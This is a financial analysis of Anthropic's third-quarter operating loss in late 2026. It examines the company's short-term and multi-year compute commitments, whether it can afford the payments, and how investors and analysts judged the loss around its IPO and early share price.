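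Some of the contracted compute may arrive late or not at all. The amended filing warns that capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if suppliers cannot get financing. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late. A delay postpones Anthropic's payments but also means buying short-term compute for longer. The possibility of repricing also means that some long-term prices are less fixed than they look.

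Opinions differ on how serious the financing problem is. Elon Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers. Musk's company SpaceX competes with those companies for Anthropic's business. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

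Moving would also cost money. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, partly because Anthropic would have to pay for duplicate capacity during the switch. That equals two or three quarters of savings, assuming short-term compute stays at its third-quarter level and carries a 45% premium. A planned move would presumably cost less.

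### How much cheaper are the long contracts?

Published prices allow a rough check on the premium. 22V Research reports a price of $16 million per megawatt for Nscale and Lambda deals using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. SpaceX's June price was $15 billion a year for about 325,000 older GPUs. If each GPU needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, SpaceX was charging about $23 million to $31 million per megawatt, or roughly 45% to 90% more than the Nscale and Lambda price.

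The price difference per unit of computing is probably even larger, because newer chips do more work with the same power. But some of the premium pays for getting machines immediately, which Nscale and Lambda could not offer if they still had to build capacity. The comparison depends on an assumption about power use, so it is weak evidence for any exact premium, but it suggests that 45% is a reasonable example.

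### How much of the capacity does Anthropic have to use?

If short-term compute costs *m* times the committed price, committing is cheaper only when:

Share of committed capacity used > 1/*m*

Suppose a machine costs $100 a day on a long contract and $145 a day at short notice. A long contract for 100 machines costs $10,000 a day, even if Anthropic doesn't use them all. If Anthropic needs 80 machines on an average day, renting them at short notice costs $11,600, so the contract saves $1,600. If it needs only 60, short-notice rental costs $8,700, so the contract costs $1,300 more. The two options cost the same at about 69 machines.

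| Premium for short-term compute | Use needed for a commitment to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| 13% | 88% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 45% | 69% |
| 65% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% |

Anthropic would easily pass this test today. It says that demand has consistently exceeded its compute and that it has underestimated its needs. It can also use spare machines for research, which already takes most of its compute. Capacity would therefore rarely sit idle, but the extra research might be worth less than the machines cost.

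The rule assumes that the short-term price stays the same for the whole contract. If it starts at $145 and falls by 10% a year, it averages about $119 over five years, and Anthropic has to use more than 84% of its committed capacity to save money. If it falls by 20% a year, the average is below $98, and the $100 contract costs more even if Anthropic uses every machine every day. Long contracts therefore save money only if compute stays scarce enough that short-term prices hold steady or fall slowly.

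Anthropic Direct makes this bet smaller by letting Anthropic reserve a building before it commits to chips. For example, a complete data center might cost $16 million a year per megawatt, including $2 million for the building, while short-term compute might cost 45% more, or $23.2 million. At those prices, reserving everything early makes sense only if Anthropic is at least 69% likely to need it. Reserving just the building makes sense if the chance is above 22%, because an unneeded building wastes $2 million while a needed one saves $7.2 million. Those savings depend on Anthropic getting chips by the time the building is ready, which is far from certain in a shortage.

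The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic ran short in 2026. According to EconoTimes, chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. A company that orders only that much should expect to run short about nine times out of ten. If short-term compute carries a 45% premium, the cheapest plan would be to order enough for the 31st percentile, where the chance of needing the last machine is 69%.

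Amodei's rule still makes sense, because Anthropic pays a premium and loses some sales if it orders too little compute, but could go bankrupt if it orders far too much. If Anthropic still follows the rule, it must think it has roughly a 90% chance of selling enough to cover its commitments, though outsiders cannot check that estimate.

The size of the commitments matters more than the premium. At a 45% premium, replacing all of the third quarter's short-term compute with multi-year contracts would have saved about $1.5 billion. Payments due over the next year average $17.45 billion a quarter, so Anthropic would lose about as much if it had no good use for 9% of that capacity.

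### Can Anthropic afford the payments?

The payments come to $17.45 billion a quarter, slightly more than third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and about 1.8 times the quarter's compute expense. If sales stopped growing, revenue would not quite cover the payments, even before salaries and other costs.

That would not necessarily mean an operating loss of the same size, because companies don't always record an expense when they pay it. If Anthropic pays $120 in advance for a year of capacity, it records an expense of $30 each quarter. If a landlord charges no rent for the first six months, the expense comes before the payment. The payments will also probably be smaller at the start of the year than at the end, as more capacity arrives.

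Leasing chips may also change where their cost appears in Anthropic's accounts. US accounting rules treat some long leases as purchases on credit. The company then records the cost of the equipment as an operating expense over several years, but doesn't count the interest as an operating expense. If Anthropic's chip leases qualify, its operating result could improve even if its total costs don't fall.

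The effect of the commitments depends mostly on sales. Cape Fear Advisors calculated two paths for revenue over the next four quarters. On the lower one, the growth rate appears to fall by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters. On the higher one, revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter.

| Sales over the next four quarters | Revenue | $69.8 billion as a share of revenue* |
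|---|---|---|
| No growth | $67.8 billion* | 103% |
| Growth keeps slowing | $81.7 billion | 85% |
| Growth stays at 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | 36% |

\* Calculated.

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter and still made an operating loss, so spending 85% would be a serious problem, while spending 36% would leave room for a large profit.

Anthropic has enough money to get through a bad year. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in available credit, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). The total of $146.7 billion is about 2.1 times the payments due over the following year, and Anthropic has since raised more in its IPO.

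That $146.7 billion would not last as long against the later bills, which average $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. It would cover about 15 months of them. At the third quarter's ratio of 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support these payments, nearly three times its third-quarter pace. Williams also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Williams expects Anthropic to pay easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but the company could struggle if demand for its products is nearing a limit.

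### What if customers leave or prices fall?

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, which is 15% of the compute payments due by September 2027 and about 1% of all its commitments. Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. It gives up some revenue now in return for sales it can count on.

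Falling token prices are a risk even if every customer stays. If prices fell by 30% and usage did not change, compute spending would rise from 58 to 83 cents per dollar of revenue. Customers would probably use more at lower prices, and better software could let the same machines produce more tokens. But Anthropic would save little by renting fewer machines, because most of its compute bill would be fixed.

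Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, expects Anthropic to find it harder to charge high prices as competing models become more alike. More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models that were less than six months old. Anthropic could therefore lose sales fairly quickly if it stopped releasing better models, which makes research spending harder to cut than it looks. That share also shows that customers switch to a better model soon after it comes out, and the next one could be a competitor's.

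The case for committing to multi-year contracts is that Anthropic misses out on profit when it is short of machines. Parekh quotes The Information's view that every server Anthropic starts using sooner "could be wildly profitable", and puts the gain at $1.3 billion for each month that capacity arrives early. This is plausible while customers are waiting for capacity, since serving them cost only about 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue in the first half. It would stop being true once Anthropic had enough machines to meet demand.

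Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in late October that Anthropic had used its capital efficiently but that this "will be tested in coming quarters as they move towards direct control" of its computing. He wrote this before the third-quarter results came out, and MarketWatch published it alongside them. With direct control, Anthropic takes on more of the risk of idle or outdated chips. Anthropic had too little long-term capacity in the third quarter, so the test Goldberg describes will come later, when it has much more.

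PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes would value Anthropic at $1.27 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion, about 11% less, if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue does not keep up. MarketWatch notes that the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 is well below $600 billion.

The gap is smaller than it looks because the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding that gives $598 billion to $623 billion, although some of that will fall due in 2031 or later. Anthropic also has four years to sign more contracts, so it could pass $600 billion even if its business does well. Whether revenue keeps up is therefore the more important part of the scenario to watch.

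## How did investors and analysts judge the loss?

Investors knew about the loss and still bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the planned range. Most analysts who rate the stock recommend buying it, mainly because they expect the company to grow, and they rarely mention the third-quarter loss in their published reasons. Morningstar, an investment research firm, gives the most specific warning about costs. It expects compute to take a larger share of revenue in the near term.

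### The IPO and the share price

Anthropic published the loss on November 2. It then set an initial price range of $70 to $78 for its shares, and on November 18 it settled on $83.

Anthropic (2026) reported an offering of 980 million shares. The underwriters, the banks that sell an IPO to investors, had an option to buy another 147 million and used all of it. According to Anthropic, the offering had raised $93.5 billion when it closed, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary bought another $26.0 billion of shares at $83 each in a private placement, which brought the total to $119.5 billion. Anthropic's share was $117.6 billion before fees, about 200 times its third-quarter operating loss (both figures are calculations).

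The private placement is weak evidence of how ordinary investors saw the compute bill. All seven buyers make chips or rent out computing capacity, so they tend to gain when AI companies spend more on compute.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| November 18 | $83 (IPO price) |
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| Late November | Fell as low as $73.85 |
| November 30 | First close above $100 |
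| December 3 | Record close of about $121* |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44, after a record high of $124.17 |

\* Calculated from the next day's percentage change.

People who bought in the IPO were down 11% at the stock's low and up about 46% by the close on December 3. The first-day prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The low and the first close above $100 come from MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), and the December 4 prices come from 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

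### Is the expensive compute temporary?

The favorable view of the quarter is that Anthropic already makes money before stock-based pay and donations, and that the extra cost of short-term compute will fade. Anthropic's filing supports this view by describing a plan to replace short-term compute. Among analysts, Melius Research comes closest to this view. 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reports that Melius expects a long-term operating margin above 30% and earnings of more than $5 a share. Melius's reasons include a lower cost per task, research spending that falls as a share of revenue, and compute that Anthropic can move between uses.

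Those earnings would also require a much larger business. Morningstar values Anthropic at $1.7 trillion, or $92 a share, which implies about 18.5 billion shares. At $5 a share, Anthropic would earn about $92 billion a year. Assuming a 30% operating margin and a 21% tax rate, it would need revenue of about $390 billion, nearly six times its third-quarter pace, by this report's calculation. Melius expects much of the earnings growth in 2029 and 2030, so its forecast is compatible with several more years of expensive compute.

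Morningstar analysts Khan and Hawthorne (2026), in *Where Anthropic’s Revenue Goes, and Why It Matters*, forecast that Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue will rise at first as its commitments take effect, probably squeezing its margins. One reason is that Anthropic pays for training in advance, so if each model costs more to train than the last, costs keep rising ahead of sales.

Their charts use data as of November 1, the day before Anthropic published its third-quarter results, so they start from the second quarter's 48 cents of compute spending per dollar of revenue. Some of the forecast increase had already happened.

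Khan and Hawthorne also estimate that SpaceX will be Anthropic's largest compute supplier in 2027, although Anthropic could leave its SpaceX contracts that spring. If Anthropic stayed all year at the full rate, it would pay about $37 billion. At a 45% premium over long-term prices, $11.5 billion of that would be extra cost, or about 9% of the 2027 revenue that Morningstar's valuation implies. The premium would have taken about the same share of third-quarter revenue (both shares are calculated). If Morningstar's estimate about SpaceX is right, Anthropic may use the expensive compute for longer than "temporary" suggests.

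### Does one profitable quarter in seven matter?

The unfavorable view is that Anthropic has never shown a lasting profit. MarketWatch counted six operating losses in seven quarters and said the computing bill had "erased" the second quarter's profit. Nolan also described the third quarter as a return to losses. No analyst with a public valuation model appears to base a case against the company on the number of quarterly losses.

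The count is accurate, but the quarters it covers are very different. Four of the six losses were in 2025, when compute alone cost more than Anthropic's revenue. The first three quarters of 2026 are more informative, and they still don't show a lasting profit. Anthropic spent $1.04 for each dollar of revenue in the first half and slightly less, $1.03, in the third quarter. The third quarter looks like a reversal only when compared with the second.

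### Does slower growth matter more than the loss?

Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that growth was the main question for some investors. Morningstar's valuation supports that focus, because the three cases in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) differ mainly in how quickly businesses adopt AI.

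| Case | Revenue growth per year, for five years | Revenue after five years* | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 22% | 2.7 times today's | $0.5 trillion |
| Base | 47% | 6.9 times | $1.7 trillion |
| Bull | More than 60% | More than 10 times | Just over $3 trillion |

\* Calculated.

Anthropic grew 47% in three months, which is as much as Morningstar's base case requires in a year. Growth can therefore slow much further without contradicting the valuation, and the third quarter alone doesn't show what rate it will settle at.

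Khan values Anthropic at about 13 times its 2027 sales in the base case and 26 times in the bull case. Dividing the valuations by those multiples gives 2027 revenue of about $131 billion in the base case but only about $115 billion in the bull case, even though the bull case is supposed to have faster growth. One of the multiples may use a different sales figure.

The cost of short-term compute is small compared with the gaps between these valuations. At a 45% premium, Anthropic would have paid about $1.5 billion extra in the third quarter. If it had to pay that amount every quarter forever, an investor who wants a 10% annual return would value the payments at about $62 billion, or $3.33 a share, which is less than 4% of Morningstar's base-case valuation.

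Investors can reasonably ignore one quarter's loss, but the compute premium would matter far more if it grew along with the company. If it always took 9% of revenue, it would cut a 30% operating margin to 21%, lowering operating profit by almost a third.

### Which analysts recommend the shares?

| Firm | Rating | Target price or estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Melius | Buy | $155 |
| Needham | Buy | $150 |
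| Wedbush | Outperform | $120 |
| Baird | Buy | 13% above the price at the time |
| Morningstar | Three stars (fairly valued) | $92 |
| Seaport | None | None |

At the start of December, at least a dozen analysts rated the shares a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to FactSet data cited by MarketWatch. The average price target among five buy ratings had been about $116 on the first day of trading, and the shares passed that within two weeks.

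中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026) reports that Needham thinks AI sales could reach 10% of a $56 trillion labor market, and that Anthropic's scale and premium brand justify a high valuation. That would be $5.6 trillion in AI sales, and Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year is about 1.2% of that. But Needham's $150 target also depends on when the market gets that large, how much of it Anthropic wins and how much profit it keeps. Needham's reported reasons don't cover these, so readers can't check the target against the third quarter's costs.

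Baird's Rob Oliver argues that investors are "too bearish" about AI and points to Anthropic's popularity with businesses and the rapid adoption of its new models. Wedbush began covering Anthropic with an Outperform rating and a $120 target (EconoTimes, 2026).

None of the six firms in the table is among the underwriters that Anthropic lists. They therefore avoid one common conflict of interest, since a bank that has just sold a company's shares has a reason to praise them. They may still have others, because many brokers earn money when clients trade. The FactSet count may include underwriters' analysts, although underwriting banks customarily wait about 25 days after an IPO before publishing research. On that schedule, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led the offering, would publish in mid-December. Macquarie is unusual because one part of the group helped sell the shares and funds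 run by another part will own data centers that Anthropic leases.

### Forecasts for the fourth quarter and 2027

No analyst appears to have published a figure for Anthropic's operating profit or loss in the fourth quarter of 2026 or in 2027. Melius's 30% margin is for the long term, and Morningstar's published forecast of lower margins does not include a number.

Anthropic's commitments allow a rough check of Morningstar's forecast that compute expense will rise relative to revenue. If payments are spread evenly within each period of the published schedule, about $81 billion falls due in calendar 2027. Morningstar's base case implies $131 billion in revenue that year, so the payments would equal 62 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, compute expense was 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Payments and expenses are different measures, but the increase is consistent with Morningstar's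 forecast.

Anthropic should be able to meet its compute commitments. Khan (2026), in *Anthropic: We Maintain Our Fair Value on First Day of Trading*, expects the IPO money and the $132 billion Anthropic already had to cover them even if revenue growth stalls. The arithmetic supports this, but the margin is narrow over the longer term. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $538 billion, including its cash and the IPO money. It would owe $452 billion under its commitments and roughly $79 billion in other costs, excluding stock-based pay and donations. That would leave about $7 billion, and the contracts without a fixed dollar amount would cost far more than that.

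Morningstar treats Anthropic's multiyear compute contracts as both a strength and a risk. Khan's *Chasing New Frontiers* (2026) cites them as one reason to expect the company to earn unusually good returns for ten years. Khan and Hawthorne call the commitments a significant risk.

Fourth-quarter costs are harder to predict because Anthropic has delayed a training run. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay around the end of November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay could reduce the need for short-term compute in December, but Anthropic would still have to pay for capacity it has already committed to. Wedbush's Ygal Arounian doesn't expect the delay to materially affect revenue unless it gets longer.

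SemiAnalysis's July forecast is a reason to be careful with any such estimate. 许's *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元* describes the forecast as a $1 billion third-quarter profit under standard accounting rules, with a margin of about 6%, although SemiAnalysis's analysts later described a measure that excludes stock-based pay. A $1 billion profit at that margin implies revenue of about $17 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. If 许's description is right, SemiAnalysis predicted revenue closely but missed the operating result by nearly $1.6 billion because costs were higher than it expected.

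The net loss will probably be much larger in the fourth quarter, whatever the operating result, because the charge on Amazon's convertible notes will recur. If the shares end December at $114.44, the charge will be about $71 billion, more than three times the third quarter's, assuming, as before, that the notes' value follows the share price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, attributes much of the nine-month net loss to this charge but calls it "one-off".

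### What can the share price show?

Buyers accepted the loss at $83 a share, which values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. It is unclear how much more they would have paid without the loss, because there was no share price from before the news to compare. Anthropic's shares began trading 17 days after the loss became public.

Strong demand pushed the IPO price above the planned range, but the range may already have allowed for the loss. MarketWatch cites a Financial Times report that the IPO valued Anthropic at less than people had expected. The loss, slower growth or a weak stock market may have contributed to the lower valuation.

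The operating loss was about 3 cents a share, while on November 30 the shares gained more than $13. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026), so the general market explains little of the gain. Amodei had just proposed a framework for regulating AI, and investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement, neither of which had much to do with the third-quarter accounts.

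Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price, even though the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. Stan reports that worries about AI helped push the main US indexes to seven-month lows that day.

The supply of shares also affects the price, because when few are available, a modest number of eager buyers can move it a long way. The IPO shares were only about 6% of the total (a calculated figure), although employees could sell a tenth of their shares from the first day. Sirois (2026), in *If Anthropic Does This It Could Reach $130 By Year End*, thought the small supply could decide whether the shares recovered from their early fall. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warned that supply would grow as insiders sold and restrictions on their shares expired.

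Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of its profits. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggests that this could push the price up further.

The fourth-quarter results will be the first that investors can react to in the market. But they will learn about sales, compute costs and stock-based pay at the same time, so the change in share price will reflect all three.
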